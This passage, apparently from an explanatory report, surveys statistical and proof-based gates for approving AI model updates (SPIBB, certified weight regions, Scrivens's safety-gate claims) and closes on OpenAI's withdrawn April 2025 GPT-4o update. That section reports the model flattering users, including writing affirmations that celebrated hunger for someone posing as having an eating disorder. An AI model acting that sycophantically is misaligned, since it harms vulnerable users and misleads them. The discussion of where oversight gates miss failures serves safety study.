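They tested the algorithm on a simulated website with 36 states and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. On the website, it reliably improved on the baseline even with few samples, when the other methods gained much less. A policy optimized for the estimated environment, with no allowance for error, could be far worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, the developer knows the physics of charging and only has to estimate how prices move among ten levels, instead of the transitions for all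 1,000 state-action pairs. This knowledge shrinks the set of plausible environments more easily than collecting data does. The algorithm did best in most of the battery tests, though each result averages only five runs.

In a 2019 version of their paper, written with Remi Tachet des Combes, Laroche and Trichelair object to the shortcut. If the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, the algorithm treats the effects of every action as known and is no longer cautious. Restoring the guarantee requires a separate safety test, which always failed in their experiments.

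### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and Trichelair's own method, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB), avoids the hard calculation. It counts how often each action appears in the log in each state. Where the count is at or below a threshold, N∧, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It divides the remaining probability among the other actions in whatever way performs best in the estimated environment.

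Suppose a website has shown three offers to 500 visitors in the same state, and the threshold is 20.

| Offer | Times shown | Estimated return | Baseline | No restriction | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard price | 350 | 0.30 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Discount | 140 | 0.45 | 28% | 0% | 98% |
| Free trial | 10 | 0.90 | 2% | 100% | 2% |

An unrestricted algorithm would give everyone a free trial based on data from ten visitors. SPIBB leaves the free trial at 2% and moves everyone else to the discount. An outside auditor could check this rule using only the log and the two policies, by counting the samples and confirming that the policies agree wherever the counts are low.

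The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N∧) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

Here V is the largest possible size of a return, and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated environment. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but keeps more of the policy fixed.

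Laroche and Trichelair tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares in which an agent must reach the far corner, with γ = 0.95. The baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 random logs and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. Unrestricted learning beat the baseline on average but had disastrous runs, sometimes even with large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst runs, except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories.

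A method that maximized the worst-case return without comparing it to the baseline's return did worse than unrestricted learning. Its agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and never went to the goal. The importance-sampling method from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* was nearly safe but improved more slowly. Laroche and Trichelair tuned every method for performance, and the importance-sampling method performed best with δ = 0.9, which provides almost no safety guarantee.

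On randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB was too cautious when the baseline was poor and the log was small. When the baseline was close to optimal, SPIBB was the only method whose worst runs stayed near the baseline. A version for neural networks, which estimates counts from how similar situations are, learned to steer a simulated helicopter using between 10,000 and 30,000 recorded steps. With a count threshold of at least 8, even its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline's, while ordinary deep learning did worse than the baseline on average.

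If the baseline has a rare action that leads to a dangerous state, SPIBB can copy that action into the new policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, which uses the log and a list of unsafe states to remove actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Shielded versions had better average and worst-case results, especially when data was scarce.

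### How much data the theorem needs

The thresholds that worked in these experiments are far too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. On the 25-square grid, returns lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline's return is 0.4, so an update can lose at most 0.4. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of about 128. If the estimated gain is 0.2, the threshold must be about 8 million samples per action for the theorem to rule out any loss.

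*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result on another small problem, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The problem has 25 positions and five actions. The baseline earns about 29.5, and choosing actions at random earns 20.7. Even a guarantee that the new policy earns at most 8 less than the baseline, which could leave it barely better than random, requires a threshold of about 1.8 million.

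Much of this comes from the factor 2^S, which makes the required number of samples grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by changing the proof but not the algorithm. It replaces each transition with many possible outcomes by a chain of two-outcome steps. For example, "buy, browse or leave" becomes "buy or not", followed by "browse or leave". The chain has the same overall probabilities, and each two-outcome step takes fewer samples to estimate.

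The number of samples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By the standard formula, this reduces the number by a factor of about 30 in a problem with 1,000 states and four actions, but by less than half on the 25-square grid. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive an even tighter second bound.

### The flaw in the soft variants

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or leaves it free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow small changes to uncertain actions instead. In each state x, the new policy must satisfy

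Σ over actions a of e(x, a) × |π₁(a|x) − π₀(a|x)| ≤ ε

where e(x, a) measures the uncertainty about the action and ε is a budget. A large change to a well-tested action uses as much of the budget as a small change to a rarely tested one. These soft variants beat SPIBB in the experiments, both on average and in the worst runs, and the paper described them as provably safe.

The main safety theorem assumes that the expected uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty, so for γ = 0.95 it can rise by at most about 5% per step. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If the log contains 100 samples of the action, it contains about 50 of each next state. Uncertainty is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so it rises by a factor of √2, or 41%, and it rises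 further with more possible next states.

On the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues used, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6, so the counterexample is not a rare case.

A second theorem in the original paper covers only policies whose actions, in every state, have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's. The original algorithms did not enforce this condition over repeated rounds of improvement, and the proof applied a statistical inequality to an estimate that was not an average of independent values. Scholl and colleagues fixed both problems by enforcing the condition and estimating each action's value as the average of the returns that followed it in the log. The new policy is then at most ε × G / (1 − γ) worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ, where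 G is the largest possible size of a return. The repaired proof still requires those returns to be independent, but returns from overlapping parts of one long trajectory generally aren't.

After a million recorded steps in the boat problem, the repaired method with a guaranteed loss of at most 8 reached 32.1 in its worst 1% of runs, compared with 43.1 for the best possible policy. A tighter inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns raised the worst-case figure to 35.4. The guarantee held in every run, which suggests that it is much too loose.

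The best-performing variant in the SPIBB family has no proof of safety. It limits increases in the probability of uncertain actions but allows any decrease. The false theorem had therefore not made the soft variants dangerous in these tests, but a gate that relied on it would have reported an unproven error rate.

### From a worst case to a probability

Suppose a worst-case gate computes its set U from the data D. What its guarantee implies depends on how U covers the truth.

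If U contains the true environment in at least 1 − δ of repetitions, whatever that environment is, then U is a *confidence region*. The gate can accept an unsafe candidate only when U misses the truth, so for every M in which s(M) < 0,

P_D(gate accepts | M) ≤ P_D(M not in U | M) ≤ δ

This is the high-probability guarantee. If instead U holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior, it is a *credible region*, and every accepted candidate satisfies

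P_M(s(M) ≥ 0 | D) ≥ P_M(M in U | D) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the posterior guarantee. Petrik and Russell prove a version of both results for lower bounds on a policy's return. A credible region can't simply replace a confidence region, because a 95% credible region with a misspecified prior can exclude the true environment much more than 5% of the time. SPIBB's guarantee is frequentist because its proof uses a confidence region, although Laroche and Trichelair call it Bayesian.

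If the confidence region contains the true environment, every policy that passes the worst-case comparison is safe, however many policies the developer tried and however they were chosen. The N × δ problem therefore doesn't arise, and the developer can use the whole log to search for a candidate instead of reserving most of it for testing.

The same holds for a series of updates based on one set. If each version is at least as good as the one before it in every environment in U, then the final version is at least as good as the first in all of them, which rules out bio-creep. The chance of any false acceptance in the series stays at or below δ. But each time the developer builds a new set from new data, there is another chance of excluding the true environment, and the error budget has to include that chance too.

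### Why the converse fails

An update can have a posterior guarantee and still fail in some environment in a credible region. The *percentile criterion* shows why. It rates a policy by the largest return y that the policy reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − δ:

P_M(J(π₁, M) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer then chooses the policy with the highest y. Laroche and Trichelair start from a related rule that applies the probability to the comparison with the baseline. Finding the best policy by the percentile criterion is NP-hard, so researchers often use the worst return over a credible region instead. That return is a valid y, but it can be much too low.

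Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one action and three possible outcomes. Two are worth 0.25 each, and the third is worth −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution (a Beta distribution extended to more than two outcomes) with average probabilities of about 48%, 48% and 4%, and δ is 0.2. In the worst case within their 80% credible region, the third outcome has probability 18%, and the return is 0.025. Lobo and colleagues report a return of 0.17 under the percentile criterion, but an exact calculation gives about 0.15.

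Suppose the requirement is a return of at least 0.1. The posterior probability that the action meets this requirement is 92%, above the required 80%, so a Bayesian gate accepts the action. The worst-case gate rejects it because its worst-case return, 0.025, is below 0.1.

The region is so large mainly because the data don't determine how the 96% is split between the first two outcomes. The split doesn't affect the return, since both outcomes are worth 0.25. But the region must be wide enough to cover that uncertainty, and because it extends equally far in every direction, it also includes environments where the bad outcome is implausibly likely.

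A set containing only the environment where the bad outcome has a probability of 7.7% would have been enough. The return there is about 0.15, the value that the action reaches with 80% posterior probability. This environment has zero probability of being the true one, yet its return is a correct lower bound. So to give a valid guarantee, a set has to contain an environment that is bad enough for the policy in question, but it doesn't have to contain the true environment with high probability.

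Petrik and Russell give two reasons why confidence regions are larger than necessary. The regions' guarantee holds for every policy at once, although the developer will deploy only one. It also holds for every possible *value function* (a list of how much each state is worth in the long run), although only the chosen policy's value function matters.

The excess grows with the size of the problem. With plenty of data, the posterior is roughly normal. A 95% bound in one direction lies 1.6 standard deviations from the center, however many states there are. A region that contains 95% of the whole distribution must extend 3.1 standard deviations in every direction if an action has five possible next states, and 11 if it has 100.

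Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, builds a set of plausible environments for the policy it will use. The set and the best policy depend on each other, so RSVF starts with a guess at the value function, builds a small set that is adequate for it, and computes the best policy for that set. If the set is not adequate for the new policy's value function, RSVF adds that function to its list of value functions and repeats the process. The procedure may never finish, in which case the developer can fall back on ordinary credible regions.

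The experiments measured how often the promised 95% lower bounds were wrong. In a problem with a single step and five possible next states, bounds from confidence and credible regions were never wrong, which means they were too cautious. RSVF's bounds were wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. In two larger problems, a swimmer in a river and the control of a growing animal population, RSVF's bounds were tighter than the others but still never wrong, partly because RSVF lets every state and action have its worst transition probabilities at once.

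RSVF adapts these smaller sets to a policy chosen from the same data, which is valid only for a posterior guarantee. A developer who wants a frequentist guarantee therefore needs either a region that covers every policy or fresh data to test the chosen one.

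## Certified regions of model parameters

The worst-case gates in the previous section check one candidate in every plausible environment. A developer can also fix the requirement and the test cases, then prove that every model within some range of parameters meets the requirement on those cases. An update that stays in that range needs no separate test.

A neural network's parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers that training adjusts. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region T around the current weights θ such that

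accuracy(θ′) ≥ L, for every θ′ in T.

They call T a *locally invariant domain*. L is the lowest acceptable accuracy on a task that the model already performs. (They express the limit as a largest acceptable error rate and write it as δ, but it is a level of performance and not an error probability.)

The developer can then train the model on new data by any method and *project* the result into T, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the region. If T is a box, with a separate range for each weight, projection moves each weight outside its range to the nearest end of that range. The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen by an attacker. It covers only the old task, so the model may still learn the new one badly. A region that contains only θ also satisfies the definition, but it blocks every update.

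Fulton and Platzer (2019) had already introduced updates that keep a safety proof intact. They called these "verification-preserving model updates" and developed them for reinforcement learning, where the model describes the agent's environment. They argued that a proof based on one correct environment model is not enough for a system that operates in varied conditions.

### Bounding every model at once

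A box contains infinitely many models, so testing each one is impossible. *Interval bound propagation* instead replaces each weight with its range and computes the resulting range of outputs.

Suppose a tiny classifier receives the input 2. It multiplies the input by 1.0 to get a score for the right answer and by 0.4 to get a score for the wrong one. If each weight can move up or down by as much as 0.1, the right score lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the wrong score between 0.6 and 1.0, so every model in this box of weights answers correctly. If each weight can move by as much as 0.4, the right score can be as low as 1.2 and the wrong one as high as 1.6, so the larger box fails because some of its models answer incorrectly.

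In a network with several layers, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. The bounds are always valid, but they get looser with depth because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. For example, if a hidden value lies between 1 and 2 and the network subtracts it from itself, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. In a deep network, the parameter ranges for the early layers may be so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen.

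The method counts a test case as correct only if every model in the box provably answers it correctly. The share of such cases is a lower bound on the test accuracy of each model in the box.

### Searching for a large region

A larger box leaves more room to learn, so the search aims for the largest one whose certified accuracy is at least L. It widens the parameter ranges in small steps, and if certified accuracy falls below L, a growing penalty narrows them again. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which direction to search in. The search therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, although the final certificate is computed from actual accuracy.

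Maximizing the size of the box turned out to be an imperfect goal. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for a second task appeared early. Later growth mostly widened the ranges allowed for weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the run and choose among them when the new task arrives.

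Knowing which weights the next task will need also helps. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model confined to a box from the plain search reached 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. When the search was given some examples of the next task and used them to choose 82.5% of the weights to hold fixed, accuracy rose to 73%. Results varied widely over the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points. The best result without such examples was about 39%. A developer who can't predict what the model will need to learn next may therefore get a valid guarantee but find that the model can learn very little within it.

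### Several tasks and many updates

If a model has learned several tasks, each task has its own region, and an update must stay in all of them. When the regions are boxes, each weight must stay within the overlap of its allowed ranges. For example, if the first task allows a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second allows it between 0.5 and 1.1, later updates must keep it between 0.5 and 0.8.

The overlap contains the current model if that model meets every requirement. As tasks accumulate, the overlap can only shrink. A developer who keeps some data from the old tasks can instead build a new box around the current model that satisfies all the requirements. In the digit experiments, this improved results considerably when the model had to tell all the digits apart.

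Bio-creep can't lower accuracy below L, because every version has to meet the same fixed limit. If a model starts at 98% accuracy and L is 90%, all later updates together can lower accuracy by at most eight percentage points. An outside auditor could check an update without any test data by comparing each weight with its allowed range. To check the box itself, the auditor would need the test cases and the certification program.

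### What the experiments covered

In the digit experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split the ten MNIST digits into five random pairs and trained a network on one pair at a time, in 100 runs. The network had two convolutional layers, with about 1,800 weights in total, and one output layer. When the model was given the pair each digit belonged to, every method of preventing forgetting worked well. When it had to distinguish all ten digits, every method lost accuracy, and the certified method did about as well as the others. A two-task run of the certified method took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box search, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet, an earlier method that also restricts weights to intervals.

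For larger systems, they certified only the last part. On CIFAR-10 images, they trained a ResNet18 network on the first task and afterwards changed only its final classifier. In the text experiments, they used fixed language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a single linear layer on top to detect hate speech or to judge sentiment in eight languages. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the first task. Accuracy on the new task sometimes matched or beat an unprotected or lightly protected baseline and sometimes fell below it. These experiments are good evidence that the method works for updates to a small classifier on top of a large model, but they don't show that it can handle updates to the large model.

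### Where probability returns

The requirement concerns all future cases of the old task, but the certificate covers only the cases in a finite sample. To close this gap, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With N held-out cases and an error probability of δ, the box meets the limit if

certified accuracy on the sample ≥ L + √[ln(1/δ) / (2N)].

With δ = 0.05, the extra term is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.2 points for 10,000. If L is 90%, the certified accuracy on 1,000 cases must be at least 93.9%.

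One such test can cover every model in the box, because a case counts as correct only if all of them get it right. As with a confidence region of environments, the developer can then try any number of updates within the box, but if the sample was unrepresentative, models anywhere in the box may be unsafe.

The inequality requires cases that were not used to choose the box. But the search in the algorithm published by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues uses the same data that trained the model, so the box may look safer than it is. A careful developer would certify the final box on fresh cases. If several saved boxes or tasks need certificates, the developer would also have to divide the error probability among them.

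A later paper, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026), addresses a similar gap. It bounds how much better a model does on its training data than on new data. Interval calculations can prove a limit on how much the trained model's loss would change if one training example were different, but the proof applies only to the dataset at hand, and the loss might be more sensitive with another dataset. The paper therefore also bounds how quickly this sensitivity can grow as more examples change, and adds a probabilistic step. With one convenient setting, this step multiplies the bound by about 3.9 at 95% confidence. The result limits the average difference between training and new-data performance over possible training sets, not the difference for the particular model a developer has trained.

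A developer can avoid sampling error by checking every relevant situation. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for policies in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The developer lists every state next to a hole and marks the actions that could lead into it. A search then finds a box of weights within which the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed state.

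The proof uses a threshold on the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has two safe actions that together have more than two thirds of the probability, at least one of them has more than a third, and every unsafe action has less than a third. The most likely action is therefore safe. With k safe actions, the threshold is k/(k + 1).

Anisimov and colleagues trained policies on one layout of holes and then updated them for another. The table shows how safe the updated policies remained on the old 4 × 4 layout, averaged over ten runs. EWC is a standard method that penalizes changes to important weights.

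| Method | Listed states with a safe action | Episodes without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned the new layout perfectly. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the other two on the new layout. Its certificate covers only the old layout and requires a complete and correct list of unsafe actions, which nobody could write for a chatbot.

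### The claim that only proofs can work

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a system that keeps modifying itself needs proof-based gates. Let αₙ and powerₙ be the probabilities that the gate accepts candidate n if it is unsafe and if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate to meet two conditions over an endless series:

- Σ αₙ is finite, so the total risk stays bounded
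- Σ powerₙ is infinite, so the gate never effectively stops accepting safe changes

The claim is that a gate that classifies candidates by their features can't meet both conditions, and that a gate based on proof can. It starts from an inequality for a single decision:

powerₙ ≤ C × αₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1.

To derive it, let R be the ratio between how often a given set of features occurs among safe candidates and how often it occurs among unsafe ones. The gate's power equals the average of R over unsafe candidates, counting only those that the gate accepts. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives, for any q above 1,

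power = E₋[R × 1{accept}] ≤ (E₋[R^q])^(1/q) × P₋(accept)^(1 − 1/q)

where E₋ and P₋ refer to unsafe candidates. The first factor is C, P₋(accept) is αₙ, and β is 1 − 1/q.

Suppose the features of safe and unsafe candidates follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, a *separation* of 1. With q = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. A gate that accepts one unsafe candidate in a million can then accept at most 0.027% of safe ones. The best possible test that accepts unsafe candidates at the same rate accepts 0.0087% of safe ones.

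If αₙ shrinks like 1/n², the bound on power shrinks like 1/n^(4/3), and the sum of these terms is finite. So the gate would accept only a finite number of candidates on average, even if every candidate were safe. The same holds whenever αₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided the average of R^q is finite for a large enough q.

Scrivens acknowledges that the proof fails for error budgets that shrink more slowly but still have a finite total, such as αₙ proportional to 1/(n ln² n). The paper says the best classifier might then meet both conditions. It does when the distributions are normal, because its power shrinks slowly enough for the sum to grow without limit.

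The theorem also requires overlap, meaning that unsafe candidates must occur wherever safe ones do. It may not apply if the weights can take only a limited number of values, or if the system stays far enough from danger that every proposed change is safe. A classifier may also be good enough for a short series of updates. The last exception is a system that restricts its updates to an already verified space, such as a certified region.

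### A million updates

For a fixed number of updates, N, and a total budget B for the αₙ, Scrivens calculates the most acceptances that any classifier could achieve with normal distributions and separation Δ:

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a million updates, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each αₙ is one in a million. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is about −4.75, adding 1 gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the classifier can accept about 87 candidates. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a proof-based gate. Both figures assume that all million candidates are safe, and the second also assumes that the proof-based gate accepts half of them.

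The comparison depends heavily on the separation. If the gate uses each candidate's average score over independent tests, the standard deviation of that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so four times as many tests double the separation.

| Evidence per candidate | Separation | Most acceptances in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 87 |
| 4× | 2 | 2,900 |
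| 9× | 3 | 40,000 |
| 16× | 4 | 226,000 |
| 25× | 5 | 597,000 |

The classifier matches the proof-based gate with about 23 times the original evidence and overtakes it with 25 times. Accepting half of a trillion updates with the same total budget would take about 50 times the original evidence per candidate, only about twice as much as for a million updates.

The number of results needed per test grows just as slowly under the formula that Wu and colleagues give for Statistical Gödel Machines. Suppose a candidate's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.10 higher than the baseline's. With a total error budget of 5%, accepting it with 80% probability takes about 2,000 paired results in the first test and about 9,300 in the millionth. A gate that kept increasing the number of results at this rate would accept 80% of such improvements indefinitely, while the total risk stayed below 5%.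 This doesn't contradict Scrivens's theorem, which assumes that the separation stays fixed or at least bounded.

More evidence doesn't always increase the separation. Re-examining a candidate's weights gives a gate no new evidence, so it has to run the candidate. If a model misbehaves only in situations that the tests never create, a safe and an unsafe candidate will get the same results however long the tests run. An automatic judge that makes the same mistake every time won't become more accurate with more grades, because its errors aren't independent. And if each improvement is half as large as the last, each test needs about four times as much data as the one before, which soon increases the data needed far more than the shrinking error budget does.

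### A narrower limit

Wu and colleagues prove a limit for gates whose evidence per test does not grow. Suppose the test levels αₖ have a total of at most δ, and each test would accept a candidate with no real gain with probability at most αₖ. Suppose also that no set of results is more than C times as likely for the real candidate as for one with no gain. Then

P(gate accepts candidate k) ≤ C × αₖ

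and the expected number of acceptances over an endless series is at most C × δ. The gate will therefore almost certainly stop accepting updates at some point, however good the candidates are.

This result covers every error budget with a finite total, including the slow ones that Scrivens's theorem does not cover, but it requires the limit C on the likelihood ratio. Such a limit exists when each test uses at most a fixed number of win-or-loss results. With normally distributed scores, a high enough score can favor the real candidate by any factor, which is why a slow budget can work there.

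The result gives no useful estimate of when the gate will stop. With at most 512 results per test, C is 2⁵¹², and for δ = 0.05 the bound is about 10¹⁵³ acceptances. Wu and colleagues also point out that the result does not imply that every system with a limited lifetime risk must stop improving, because a system can collect more evidence or combine evidence across tests.

### The proof-based gate is also a classifier

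The gate Scrivens proposes starts from a controller known to be safe with some margin. For example, a simulated robot may stay at least a distance m from every obstacle. A *Lipschitz constant* limits how far the robot's path can shift for a given change in the weights. Dividing m by this constant gives a radius r, and a change smaller than r can't use up the margin. The gate accepts every candidate within r of the original weights and rejects all others.

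This rule also sorts candidates into two classes by their features, so the theorem would apply to it if safe and unsafe candidates overlapped everywhere. The theorem does not apply because the ball contains no unsafe candidates, which makes the overlap assumption false there. The same would be true of a trained classifier that learned the same ball. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the developer has to know of a region without unsafe models, and a proof is one way to know. Safe and unsafe candidates can still overlap for a classifier that uses only a few summary features, because very different models may share the same summary.

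The 500,000 figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the accepted candidates could all lie in one small ball around the same starting model, and a candidate can be "safe" in this comparison without being an improvement.

The experiments in Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, are a weak test of the theorem, although they do show that some classifiers are poor gates. All 18 classifiers failed on a robot controller with 240 weights. Fifteen of them judged candidates by their weights or by 13 summary numbers, without running the candidates. One deep network classified all its training examples correctly, yet its false acceptances added up to 52. On three other simulated robots, the measured separation between safe and unsafe candidates was only 0.06 to 0.09.

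Most of these classifiers kept a roughly constant false acceptance rate, so their false acceptances would add up without limit. The theorem concerns gates that become stricter over time. One gate that the developer retrained did become stricter, but it soon rejected everything. Two gates that ran full simulations of each candidate made no false acceptances in 200 steps and still accepted dozens of safe changes. A full check took about 0.4 seconds, whereas the ball only required measuring a distance, which took 0.01 milliseconds.

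The ball's main test also used easier proposals, with random changes 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. For this controller, the margin was 0.326 and the estimated constant was 44.6, so the ball's radius was 0.0073. The ball accepted all 500 changes, and all were safe, but a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. If the changes were as large as those used for the classifiers, the ball would accept fewer than one in a million.

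### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens also tested the ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Training used a method called LoRA and changed only 147,456 added parameters. A candidate was safe if its *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was below 32.6. The trained model's perplexity was 16.3. All 50 random candidates inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of 100 outside it.

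The guarantee depends on an estimated constant. Scrivens measured how much perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five, which gave 0.168. But a random step in 147,456 dimensions typically moves only about 1/384 of its length along any given direction. If perplexity rises steeply in one direction, random probes will mostly miss it, and a factor of five would not correct for this. Training and attacks both change parameters in directions chosen for their large effect, so they are more likely to move along the steep one.

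With this constant, the margin allows a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the trained parameters, so this arbitrary cap determined the ball that the experiment tested. With a constant derived from a formula, the allowed radius in each layer of GPT-2 is only 0.00018, enough for three or four training steps.

Scrivens reports that the gate accepts 35.2% of safe candidates, or 50 / (50 + 92). This rate depends on how many candidates the experiment drew inside and outside the ball, so it isn't an estimate of how many real updates the gate would accept. With 500 candidates inside instead of 50, it would have been 84%.

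Estimated constants have already failed in a smaller test. When Scrivens added obstacles to a robot arm simulation, in one of five runs the gate made six false acceptances in 400 checks, though it was supposed to make none.

A larger test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The ball accepted 158 of 200 training steps, and each of the other 42 triggered a safety check with ten harmful prompts. The model passed every check. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end. The method saves time by skipping the prompts whenever the ball accepts a step, so neither run could have detected a violation at those steps.

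A system eventually has to leave its first region to keep improving. Scrivens's gate then checks the new model, measures its margin and draws a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm without obstacles, ten successive balls let the controller move about 17 times the first radius, with no detected errors. Certified boxes can move in the same way, but if the requirement concerns future cases, each new box uses up part of the error budget, as each new uncertainty set does. With a total budget of 5%, the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] and 10,000 fresh cases per box, the sampling allowance grows from 1.4 percentage points for the first box to 2.5 for the hundredth.

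## The GPT-4o update that was withdrawn in April 2025

A statistical gate, like a certified region, covers only the measures that the developer chose. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well on the company's chosen measures, then withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the incident, describes the new responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this fault, *sycophancy*, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated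 hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

### How the update passed its review

OpenAI trains GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says in its second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

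An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback scores them 5 and 9. Two changes each shift ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to user feedback.

| Weight of main signal | Reward for balanced answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, before the changes | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70%, after either change alone | 7.1 | 6.9 |
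| 60%, after both | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A developer who tested each change separately would see the model still learning to give balanced answers. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

The company had four kinds of checks for a new version:

- *Offline evaluations* used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
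- *Safety evaluations* could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- *A/B tests* gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- *Expert testers* talked with the model at length. Some of them said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

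None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well to it, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

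*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

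OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review. The difference matters because a specific warning about flattery is much stronger evidence than a vague feeling that something is wrong.

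### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The restored version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as an update from late March, called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. A gate that compared HH with GG could at best have kept flattery at GG's level. OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit on flattery to rule out both versions.

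The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only about four days, so it probably can't explain most of these cases.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations, an optional early trial for some updates and fuller release notes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

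### What a valid test would have approved

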